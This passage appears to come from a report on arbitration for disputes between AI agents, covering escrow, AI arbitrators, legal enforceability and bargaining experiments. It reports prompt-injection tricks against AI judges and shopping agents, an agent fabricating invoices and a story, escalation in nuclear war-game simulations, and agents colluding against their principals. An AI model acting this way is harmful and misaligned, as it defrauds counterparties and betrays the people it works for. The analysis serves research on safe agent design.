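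The Agent Commerce Protocol instead uses an outside evaluator, which might be an AI agent. Another *SoK* survey, on the security of agents in commerce, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly control it. A seller could also create many evaluator identities to improve its chance of getting one it controls. Escrow guarantees that the loser pays, but the evaluator can be corrupted in the same ways as an arbitrator.

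de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, make a related objection. Escrow can act on a decision but can't produce one. They propose clearing, a process that determines whether an agent did what it promised, who caused any failure and what payment should follow. The two companies first turn their order into a precise contract and specify what quality of evidence it requires. Several checkers then review the result, and these can include programs, AI models and people. No significant payment may depend on evidence below the agreed standard.

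The $800 order for "current closures" shows the limits of both approaches. An escrow program could check that the seller sent a readable file for the right region, but it would need a definition of "current". If the companies had set the program to pay whenever the file passed the tests it could run, the seller would get the $800. If they had set it to refund any order with an undefined term, the buyer would get its money back and could keep a useful file.

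Such a default resembles Britain's old knock-for-knock formula. It's cheap, and it may be good enough while ambiguous orders are rare. If 10 of 1,000 orders are ambiguous and the program always pays the seller, buyers lose at most $8,000 on purchases of $800,000. But sellers would then have a reason to describe their products vaguely. If 100 orders became ambiguous, buyers could lose up to $80,000.

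Clearing would handle the order better if someone noticed that "current" was ambiguous while turning the order into a contract. The software could then ask the buyer to choose a maximum age for the data, which might prevent a dispute. If nobody noticed, both companies could have perfect copies of the order and complete records of when each closure was confirmed, and still disagree about what "current" meant. The checkers would then have to interpret the word, which is what an arbitrator does.

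Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests choosing a method based on the deal's value, the parties' trust in each other and the cost of seeking a remedy. It recommends automatic checks for large numbers of low-value transactions and escrow for more valuable ones, and lets companies combine methods. For the $800 order, the companies could put the money in escrow, let a program decide whenever a clear test exists, and send only disputes about wording to an arbitrator. If each side spent an hour on such a dispute at $60 an hour, they would spend $120 on staff time, plus $16 on arbitrators at ADRP's rate. That $136 total would be reasonable for an $800 order but not for a $30 one.

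## AI systems as arbitrators

Suppose an online marketplace handles a million orders a day between AI agents, and buyers dispute 1% of them. That makes 10,000 disputes a day. Over a year, it is more than three times the number American insurers file with Arbitration Forums. If each dispute took a human arbitrator an hour, the marketplace would need 1,250 arbitrators working eight-hour days. Many of the orders would also be worth less than an hour of an arbitrator's time, which is why ADRP, the draft protocol for AI agents, gives most disputes over small orders to panels of AI arbitrators.

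The American Arbitration Association launched a more cautious system, the AI Arbitrator, in November 2025. It only drafts awards, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues them.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and at first it handled only construction disputes. It now also covers two-party commercial disputes that the arbitrator can decide from documents alone. According to the Association's *AI Arbitrator Release 1.6*, the claim must be for money, and the tool isn't available for binding arbitration in California.

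The road-closure dispute could therefore qualify. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the seller would file a short description of its $10,000 claim and pay $2,500. The buyer would have ten business days to respond and agree to the procedure. If the buyer refused, the seller would get its fee back, and the case would go to ordinary arbitration if the contract provided for that. Companies can agree to the procedure before any dispute, but the rules don't make clear what happens if one later changes its mind.

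The seller then submits its arguments and evidence, the buyer answers, and the seller can reply. Each has ten business days per submission. The AI extracts the claims from these documents and summarises the claims, evidence and legal sources. Each company checks the summaries of its own material. If the AI recorded the buyer's complaint as "the file was faulty" when the buyer meant that the data was too old, the buyer could correct it then. The AI then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and both companies can comment.

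The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list. According to *Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute?* (Lerner, 2026), the AI first checks for conflicts of interest. A company can object that the arbitrator is biased or careless, and as the rule is written, the association then replaces the arbitrator without having to decide whether the objection is justified. The rules don't limit the number of objections, so a company could object repeatedly to cause delay.

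The arbitrator reads the summaries and the companies' comments and edits the list of issues. The AI then analyses each issue and drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite before signing. The companies see neither the analysis nor the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. They therefore can't tell how much of the draft the arbitrator changed.

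If both companies used all their time, the case would last nine weeks plus the period for comments. The law firm Akin Gump's briefing *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* (2026) reported that the association expected a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would cut the time by 40% to 50%, but the association advertises time savings of only 20% to 25%, and cost savings of 35% to 45%.

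These figures can't have come from many completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent to its use. The association's product page doesn't give the number of awards or any measure of their accuracy. Useful figures would include how often the human arbitrators change who wins, and how often they would have reached the same result without seeing a draft.

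The $2,500 fee covers the association's costs and the human arbitrator's pay, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. The award can require the loser to pay these costs. When it does, the seller gains on average from filing its $10,000 claim if its chance of winning is above 20%. For an $800 order, it would need a 76% chance. At this price, the marketplace's disputes would cost $25 million a day. The AI Arbitrator makes ordinary commercial arbitration cheaper, but it doesn't solve the problem of very small claims. Removing the human arbitrator might solve it, if AI systems could judge well enough alone.

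### How AI judges compare with human ones

Two experiments have given AI models cases that federal judges had already decided for research. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran used an appeal in a war-crimes case, varying whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy swayed the 31 judges in the original experiment, though it was legally irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and changing its instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

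Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). This case concerned a car accident, and its outcome depended on which state's law applied. Every time, GPT-5 reached the result the researchers considered legally correct, while 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time.

The judges did not necessarily decide badly. Some had to apply a flexible standard instead of a firm rule, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about the correct result under a standard. Still, a commercial arbitrator should usually follow the contract, so a model that closely follows legal rules seems quite well suited to the job. It would be less useful in a dispute over an order for "current closures", where no rule defines the disputed word.

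An AI judge should also give the same answer when it gets the same case twice. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this with 500 questions based on real cases, each with two parties and arguments for both. They asked leading models of the time each question repeatedly, with the randomness setting at its lowest. The most consistent model picked different winners on roughly a tenth of the questions, and the least consistent on about half.

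These were hard cases, and easy ones would probably produce fewer reversals. But unstable rulings encourage appeals. Under ADRP, appealing an $800 order costs $120. Even if the loser thinks a second panel has only a 20% chance of reversing the order, the appeal is worth $160 on average before the fee.

The order of the arguments can also affect an AI judge's decision. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Shi and colleagues had 15 AI judges compare pairs of answers to general questions and software tasks, in more than 150,000 evaluations. Many judges' choices depended on which answer came first, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the difference in quality between the answers. This is worrying for arbitration because the cases that don't settle are often close.

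A scheme could have an AI judge decide every case twice, with a different side's argument first each time, and send the case to a human if the results differed. If the results differed in 15% of the marketplace's disputes, about 190 human arbitrators could handle those at an hour each, compared with 1,250 to hear every dispute. However, an AI judge can reach the same wrong result both times, in which case the dispute would not go to a human.

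A third concern is that AI judges may prefer text that resembles their own. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine AI judges' scores with human experts' ratings of more than 5,000 answers to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave unduly high scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same company.

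Parties could also try to trick the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) had AI judges decide whether submitted answers matched a correct reference answer. Some submissions contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", yet several judges often marked them correct, in the worst cases more than half the time. Training a judge on examples of the trick greatly reduced the problem, but a dishonest party could look for another one. For instance, a data seller could hide an instruction to the arbitrator in a file it submits as evidence.

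Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests newer models may apply legal rules more reliably. The tests of ordering, favouritism and trickery also used ordinary questions rather than legal claims. These results show what an AI arbitration scheme should test for before it opens, but they don't measure how often its awards would be wrong.

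### When the arbitrator and one party use the same model

Suppose the seller's agent and the arbitrator both run on one company's model, while the buyer's agent runs on a competitor's. In a close case, the arbitrator might find the seller's arguments more persuasive because a similar model wrote them.

A misreading shared by an agent and the arbitrator could do more damage. If the seller's agent took "current closures" to include anything from the past week, an arbitrator built on the same model might do the same. Hiding the companies' names from the arbitrator wouldn't help, because the error wouldn't come from favouring either company.

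The seller could also rehearse its argument on the arbitrator's model. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of accepting any given wording of a weak claim, and the seller privately tries 20 wordings. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The seller would then submit a wording that worked. The buyer's reply might still defeat the claim, but the buyer couldn't rehearse as effectively without access to the same model.

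The American Arbitration Association reduces this inequality by selling everyone access to its Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's documents and produces a non-binding decision. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) presents the simulator as an aid to planning and settlement. If both companies learn that the seller's case is weak, they may well settle. But a company could also use the simulator to find the wording that gets the most favorable decision from the AI.

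An arbitrator would often share a model with one side's agent. If three AI companies each supplied a third of the agents and a third of the arbitrators, the arbitrator would share a model with exactly one side in 44% of disputes. A scheme could require both sides to disclose their models and then choose an arbitrator from the third company. A party might add a second model to its agent to disqualify an arbitrator it disliked, so the scheme should go by the models in use when the parties made the deal.

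A separate model could also rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style. This would remove some of the advantage of familiar wording, but it might lose important details. The arbitrator could also still share one side's misreading. Human arbitrators can be partial too, as the Croatia–Slovenia case showed, but a biased human affects only the cases that person hears, while the same flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of awards before anyone noticed.

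### The award that a Quebec court annulled

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a clinic had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public healthcare institution. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a deadline, but an AI tool had made up every legal source he cited.

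The clinic's side first argued that the deadline was unlawful. The court disagreed and said that an arbitrator's legal error wouldn't justify annulment anyway, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. But it accepted the second argument, that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", as quoted in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reported that the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

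The healthcare institution therefore, through no fault of its own, lost an award that may have been correct. This is a serious risk for any company that wants a dispute to end, because a winner that has to arbitrate again gets little benefit from a cheap award.

The court did not ban AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award can stand if AI played only a minimal or secondary part. But it may be hard to tell how large that part was. This arbitrator was caught because of the invented sources, but an arbitrator who copied a well-written draft with accurate citations might never be caught. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance when there are no obvious mistakes.

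Awards from the AI Arbitrator should be safer, because both companies consent to a preliminary decision by AI, and a human with the power to change that decision signs the award. That argument weakens if the human hardly reads the case. At five minutes a case, about 105 people could sign the marketplace's 10,000 daily awards, but a court might reasonably doubt that they had decided the cases themselves.

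### Whether American courts would enforce an award made only by AI

*The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) argues that American courts can't enforce an award under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human made it, even if both companies agreed to the procedure. Congress passed the Act in 1925, when legal dictionaries defined an arbitrator as a person. The Act also lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them", a phrase that doesn't easily describe sending testimony to a program. Evans thinks courts must give these words their 1925 meaning and leave any change to Congress.

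A court can set an award aside on grounds that include fraud, evident partiality, misconduct and exceeding the arbitrator's powers. Evans argues that these grounds assume an arbitrator capable of moral failure. If an AI system invents a legal source or favours sellers because of its training, it has arguably committed neither misconduct nor partiality in the legal sense. A court that enforced AI awards might then have no way to reject a badly flawed one. Evans calls this the "vacatur gap", after the legal term for setting an award aside.

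The gap may be smaller than he suggests. A court can set aside an award procured by fraud, and a company that hides instructions to the arbitrator in its evidence has arguably committed fraud itself, regardless of what the arbitrator is capable of. A court could also find that an AI system had exceeded its powers if it awarded $20,000 under a contract that capped awards at $10,000. But a loser who could show only that the model tends to favour sellers would find it harder to have the award set aside.

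The main argument for allowing AI arbitrators is party autonomy. The Supreme Court has said that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. On this view, if two companies may choose almost any person to decide their dispute, they should also be able to choose a program that both trust more. Evans names Professor Szalai as an opponent who relies on the Act's purpose rather than its 1925 wording. Evans replies that the Act protects the companies' freedom only for procedures that count as arbitration. They could agree to toss a coin, but he doesn't think the Act would make a court enforce the result.

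Evans's argument from the text seems fairly strong, given the weight the current Supreme Court gives to the original meaning of statutes. He also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before it hands over decisions of great economic and political importance. This argument is less convincing, because the doctrine normally limits government agencies, and no agency is claiming any power here.

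Enforcement abroad could be harder still. Evans notes that Portugal and the Netherlands require arbitrators to be natural persons, as does France for domestic cases. Akin Gump warns that a losing party could use the New York Convention, the treaty on foreign awards, to argue that an award drafted by AI was not "made by arbitrators". The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, which administers many international cases, has advised arbitrators since 2024 not to delegate decisions to AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026).

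Enforcement matters less if the money is in escrow, because the loser would have to sue to get it back. Suing would rarely be worthwhile for $800 but might be for $80,000, and a court that didn't recognise the award could hear the whole dispute from the beginning.

### Why Arbitration Forums bans AI decisions and Circle wants them

Arbitration Forums is stricter than the Quebec court. Its arbitrators must not use AI to generate or influence a decision, or enter any case information into an AI tool. They may use one for proofreading, but only if they don't share confidential data.

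The organisation gives two reasons for the rule. Each arbitrator has to declare that a decision reflects their own understanding of the law and the facts, and the case files are confidential. A private AI system that kept no data would largely resolve the concern about confidentiality, but not the one about the declaration. The organisation would also find it hard to detect an arbitrator who broke the rule at home.

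Arbitration Forums can be strict because its members already supply thousands of arbitrators who can decide a car accident case cheaply from a short file. The insurers may also find it easier to accept a decision they can't appeal if they know an experienced adjuster made it. AI could save the adjusters some time, but a few awards that cite invented law might make members doubt the rest.

Customers of Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, can use AI agents to make very small automatic payments. A human hearing would often cost more than the amount in dispute. In October 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a plan to let AI jurors or arbitrators join human arbitrators in reviewing disputed work by AI agents and deciding whether to release the payment. The system would run on Circle's Arc blockchain network and involve staking. According to EconoTimes' *Circle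 CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, Allaire did not present it as already available.

The cost depends on which cases humans review. If they spent an hour on every case, Circle would save little by using AI. If they heard only appeals, and losers appealed 5% of the marketplace's 10,000 daily disputes, about 63 arbitrators could do the work. Most losers would then never have a human review their case, although they could pay for a review if the amount in dispute justified it.

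Using several AI jurors would improve accuracy only if they made different mistakes. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time. If all five run on the same model and always agree, the figure stays at 80%. Staking could make shared mistakes more likely. If jurors lost money for disagreeing with the majority, as UMA's voters do on Polymarket, their operators would have a reason to choose whichever model most of the other jurors used.

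## Experiments on how AI agents bargain, escalate and keep agreements

An arbitrator gets a case only after two agents have failed to settle a dispute or one has broken a promise. The experiments covered here test how AI agents bargain and whether they cooperate. Some have agents haggle over prices, some offer them binding contracts in games where each player gains by cheating, and some put them in charge of rival countries in a crisis. None tests a standing arbitration agreement between agents of rival principals.

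### When one side has the better model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget that it was supposed to keep private if possible. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

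DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest bargainers. The table shows its results against itself and against weaker models in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
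| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

The average price was over $1 million, so the houses largely determine the last column. A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, partly because two strong agents settled at about 6% below retail. A weak buyer could lose only that 6% before it was paying the full retail price, while a weak seller could fall all the way to its wholesale cost. Even the smaller loss, about 2%, would cost a company that spends $1 million a year about $20,000.

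In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. All of these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model.

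Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the mean price of about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

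The participants hardly noticed the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books through their agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but they often had too little information about what their principals wanted. When Anthropic reran the markets with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

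Arbitration can't do much about a gap in bargaining skill. An agent that sells a bicycle for $38 with its principal's permission has made a valid deal, and the buyer has broken no promise. The seller may not know that it could have got more. A stronger agent might also negotiate a more favourable arbitration clause and later write a more persuasive claim. A single agreement with the same terms for every signatory, like the American insurers', would at least stop agents from bargaining over the clause.

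### Errors that could end in a dispute

An agent that exceeds its authority gives the two companies grounds for a dispute. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers running on Qwen2.5-7B overspent their budgets in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Sellers also sold below cost, at rates from 0.3% for o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The test was deliberately hard, which partly explains these rates. One of the five budgets was 20% below the seller's cost, so the buyer should have walked away. No buyer broke a budget that was at or above the retail price. Still, if a customer later disowns a purchase, the seller could fairly reply that it had no way of knowing the budget.

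Showing the seller a mandate that states the buyer's limit would solve that problem, but the seller could then raise its price towards the limit. In the experiment, some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and the seller raised its price towards that figure. A few ended up paying more than retail. It might be better for a third party to hold the limit and confirm only whether the final price falls within it. The seller should get only one check per deal, because it could otherwise work out the limit by trying many prices.

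Companies may also disagree about whether they have a deal. Zhu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to determine from each exchange whether the buyer had accepted. If two companies used different models for this, one might start preparing an order that the other thought was still under discussion. Requiring both agents to sign a final order would prevent most of these disputes.

False descriptions are another likely source of disputes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a business that offered particular items and features at a low price. In some trials, one business's description included invented awards or reviews, or instructions planted for the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Planted instructions often led agents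 using GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

A customer misled in this way would have a good claim if it could prove what the description contained when its agent read it, but the seller might have changed the text since. A fingerprint of the contract terms, as in the Legal Context Protocol, wouldn't help unless it also covered the description. An arbitration scheme for AI agents should therefore require them to save the pages they relied on, including any text that a person wouldn't normally see.

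Bansal and colleagues also found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Every model chose the first proposal at least 60% of the time, and some always did. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better product. A buyer that regrets such a purchase wouldn't usually have a claim, though it might if the product lacked a feature the seller had promised and the buyer's agent, in its haste, had overlooked this.

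Agents sometimes invent facts without trying to cheat. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with someone's dog made up a story about having been busy moving into a new home. This did no harm, but if a sales agent made up the age of a data file, the buyer would have grounds to reject the file.

Some errors affect companies that never agreed to deal with the agent. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial where seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. The strangers couldn't have taken the invoices to arbitration unless they and the agent's principal had both joined a scheme that covered them. Such an agent could also file arbitration claims for work it hadn't done, though a filing fee would discourage this.

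### A payoff table with and without a penalty

Suppose two companies agree to exchange road-closure data, and each can send either current data or an old file. Current data costs the sender $1,000 more than an old file but is worth $2,000 more to the recipient. If both send old files, each company earns $1,000. The middle column of the table below shows the resulting payoffs.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The payoffs, at $1,000 per point, are the ones *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test AI agents. The last column adds a binding promise that a company sending an old file will pay the other $1,500.

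| What the companies send | Payoffs without a penalty | Payoffs with a $1,500 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both send current data | $2,000 each | $2,000 each |
| One sends current data, the other an old file | Honest company $0, cheat $3,000 | $1,500 each |
| Both send old files | $1,000 each | $1,000 each |

The $1,500 penalty turns a company's $1,000 gain from sending an old file into a $500 loss. In the last row, both companies owe the penalty, so the payments cancel out. Any penalty above $1,000 makes sending current data the better choice.

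This assumes that somebody always knows who cheated. Suppose instead that an arbitrator decides, and let q be the chance that it finds against a company that sent an old file. Let e be the chance that it wrongly finds against a company that sent current data. Cheating then raises a company's expected penalty by (q − e)P, where P is the size of the penalty. The company does better by being honest if

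P > $1,000/(q − e)

If the arbitrator catches 80% of cheats but also finds against 20% of honest companies, the penalty has to exceed $1,667 to deter cheating. If those figures are 55% and 45%, it has to exceed $10,000. Both amounts double if losers pay only half of what they owe. An inaccurate arbitrator can therefore still keep companies honest, but only with penalties that would seem very unfair to an honest company that lost.

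### Whether agents sign, and whether they then cooperate

The idea of letting AI agents write such contracts comes partly from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christoffersen, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Damani, 2024). The agents learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. These contracts mitigated social dilemmas among the agents. Tewolde and colleagues explain that some forms of contract can rule out wasteful outcomes in theory, but may divide the gains very unequally.

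Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that letting each player unilaterally commit to payments can't solve the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore use staged payments or require the other players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, and were told to maximise their own points. Before playing the contract version, each agent proposed a contract and voted for the proposals it approved of. The agents then chose whether to accept the winning contract.

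In three of the four games, the models usually agreed on a contract. At least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players then accepted the winning contract even more often. The exception was a trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who can keep the returns. Most of the models also had trouble writing a good contract for that game.

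The experiment compared contracts with three other ways of encouraging cooperation. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In another, they changed partners but could see each other's past behaviour. The third let players hand their decision to what the researchers call a mediator, a program that follows a published plan and doesn't help the parties talk as an ordinary mediator would. In the data exchange, a suitable plan would send current data on behalf of both companies if both had handed over the decision, but an old file if only one had, so a company could join without fear of being cheated.

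The next table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% means everyone cheated and 100% means everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | With all six models equally common | After users switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also visible | 23% | Not tested |
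| Reputation, with only partners' own history visible | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Program acting for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

With no arrangement, the newer models nearly always cheated. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it, so it did worse than if everybody had cheated. This suggests that a company shouldn't rely on a rival's agent to cooperate without an arrangement. It doesn't mean that the newer models would cheat in business, since the experimenters had told them to pursue points in a game without laws or customers.

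In theory, all five arrangements can sustain full cooperation under the conditions the researchers used. With an 80% chance of another round, a company in the data exchange expects to earn $2,000/(1 − 0.8) = $10,000 if both stay honest. If it cheats once and the other company never cooperates again, it expects $3,000 + 0.8 × $1,000/(1 − 0.8) = $7,000. Yet agents in repeated play achieved only 59% of the possible gain while the weaker models were still common. A new arbitration scheme would probably start with a similar mixture of models, so the first column is the better guide to its early years.

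Contracts didn't benefit every model equally. Gemini without extended reasoning got 114% of the gain it would have made if everyone had cooperated instead of cheating, while Claude got 56%. Full cooperation gives the players the largest possible total in these games, so Gemini's extra earnings must have come at the other players' expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when it had a contract. A high signing rate therefore doesn't prove that the terms are good for every signatory, so a company should read a standing agreement before its agent signs.

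The poor results for reputation are relevant to schemes that rely on expulsion or public records of misconduct. When a player sees that a stranger once cheated, it has to decide whether the stranger was exploiting an honest partner or punishing a dishonest one. The models did slightly worse when they also saw the history of earlier partners, even though that history should have helped them tell the difference. A public list of arbitrators' findings could be easier to use, because the arbitrators would already have decided who was at fault, but the experiment didn't test this.

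It also doesn't test whether an agent that loses a ruling will pay, which is the hardest part of keeping an agreement. An agent could break the spirit of a deal, but the game applied every contract payment automatically, and everyone could see who had cheated. The results are closer to evidence about an escrow with a perfectly accurate test than about a case like the Beagle Channel award. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation among agents can harm everyone else, as when sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high.

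### What happens when agents threaten each other

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of opposing sides in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none accommodated its rival or withdrew, even under acute pressure. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

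Experiments of this kind date back to at least 2024, when Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in war games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the subject to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

If commercial agents reacted to threats in the same way, an arbitration scheme could get many unnecessary cases. Suppose a seller's agent threatens to file a $10,000 claim unless the buyer pays $6,000. If the buyer expects to lose $6,500 by fighting, it should pay. An agent that treats the threat as a challenge might instead file its own claim, and both companies would pay for a hearing they could have avoided.

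There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. A leader who backs down in a nuclear crisis may put a whole country at risk, whereas a company that settles usually loses some money. Companies can also split a sum, and courts can enforce their agreements. The models may partly have been imitating the history and fiction about nuclear crises in their training data, and that material would have little influence on how they handle a dispute over a data file.

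Commercial bargaining experiments have had less alarming results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer that privately knew its demand negotiated quantity and payment with a seller that didn't. Such private information is one of Fearon's explanations for war, yet the agents agreed 98.9% of the time. Ignoring the cost of delay, they achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. However, they took almost three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. If each extra round reduced the deal's value by 5%, the delay would cost the two companies about 8% of that value.

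Those agents were making a new deal, and nobody had accused anyone of breaking an old one. Agents might become more stubborn once each has a record that seems to prove it right. But the high rate of agreement suggests that the refusal to back down in the nuclear simulation isn't a fixed trait of language models. How they escalate probably depends heavily on the role and options they are given.

Some commercial agents have the opposite problem and settle too easily. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers with large budgets won discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than buyers with small budgets did. If a company told its agent that it could pay up to $8,000 to end a dispute, the agent might accept a demand for $7,900 without trying to reduce it. Other agents, especially weak buyers with low budgets, kept haggling until the 30-round limit. An arbitration scheme could deal with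 this by setting a deadline after which either side may file.

### An experiment on arbitration itself

Each kind of experiment covers part of what a company would want to know before letting its agents rely on a standing arbitration agreement.

| Experiments | Part of the question covered | Part left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price bargaining and marketplaces | Whether agents reach deals, and which mistakes they make | What happens when a company challenges a deal |
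| Contracts and other aids to cooperation | Whether agents accept binding terms, and cooperate once they have | An arbitrator who can be wrong, and a loser who can refuse to pay |
| Simulated nuclear crises | How agents react to threats | A commercial claim that an arbitrator can decide |

A direct test would not be hard to build. Two agents could decide whether to sign an arbitration agreement before learning which of them would be the buyer. They would then trade data, and some orders would contain an ambiguous word such as "current". Each agent would see only its own company's records. If they disagreed, they could settle, go to an arbitrator for $500 a side or go to court for $2,000 a side. Researchers could count how often the agents settled and check whether cheap arbitration leads to more hearings.

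The most useful stage would come after the ruling, when the loser could either pay the $10,000 award or refuse and leave the scheme. If membership is worth nine times its yearly saving, as in the insurers' example, an agent that cared only about its principal's money would pay if membership saved more than about $1,111 a year. The researchers could vary that saving to find out whether agents pay because it saves their principal money or because they promised to.

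The test should also include human principals. An agent might pay every award until its principal orders it to stop after an expensive loss. Half of the principals could be allowed to stop payment, while the other half would have to leave the money in escrow. Researchers would need about 430 awards in each group to distinguish a 95% compliance rate from a 90% rate with reasonable confidence. Software agents could easily produce that many awards, but finding 430 people who have just lost real money would be expensive.

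## Collusion between agents that are supposed to compete

A standing arbitration agreement gives the agents of competing companies a regular reason to talk, often in confidence. They exchange evidence, propose settlements and meet again in the next case. Agents for two data sellers could use these exchanges to agree on higher prices. The agents could also cooperate against their own principals by trading concessions that neither company would have approved.

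### When both agents drop a good claim

Suppose the two software companies have settled the bill for the road-closure file, but each still has a complaint. The seller wants the buyer to delete its copy of the file. Deletion is worth $8,000 to the seller and would cost the buyer $1,000. The buyer wants the seller's agent to stop flooding its website with requests. Stopping the requests is worth $8,000 to the buyer and would cost the seller $1,000. Both claims would succeed, and each hearing would cost each side $500.

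Each company judges its agent by how few rulings go against the company. The agents therefore agree that both will drop their claims.

| For each company | Both claims heard | Both claims dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of winning its own claim | $8,000 | $0 |
| Cost of obeying the other ruling | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Cost of two hearings | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Total | $6,000 | $0 |
| Rulings against the company | 1 | 0 |

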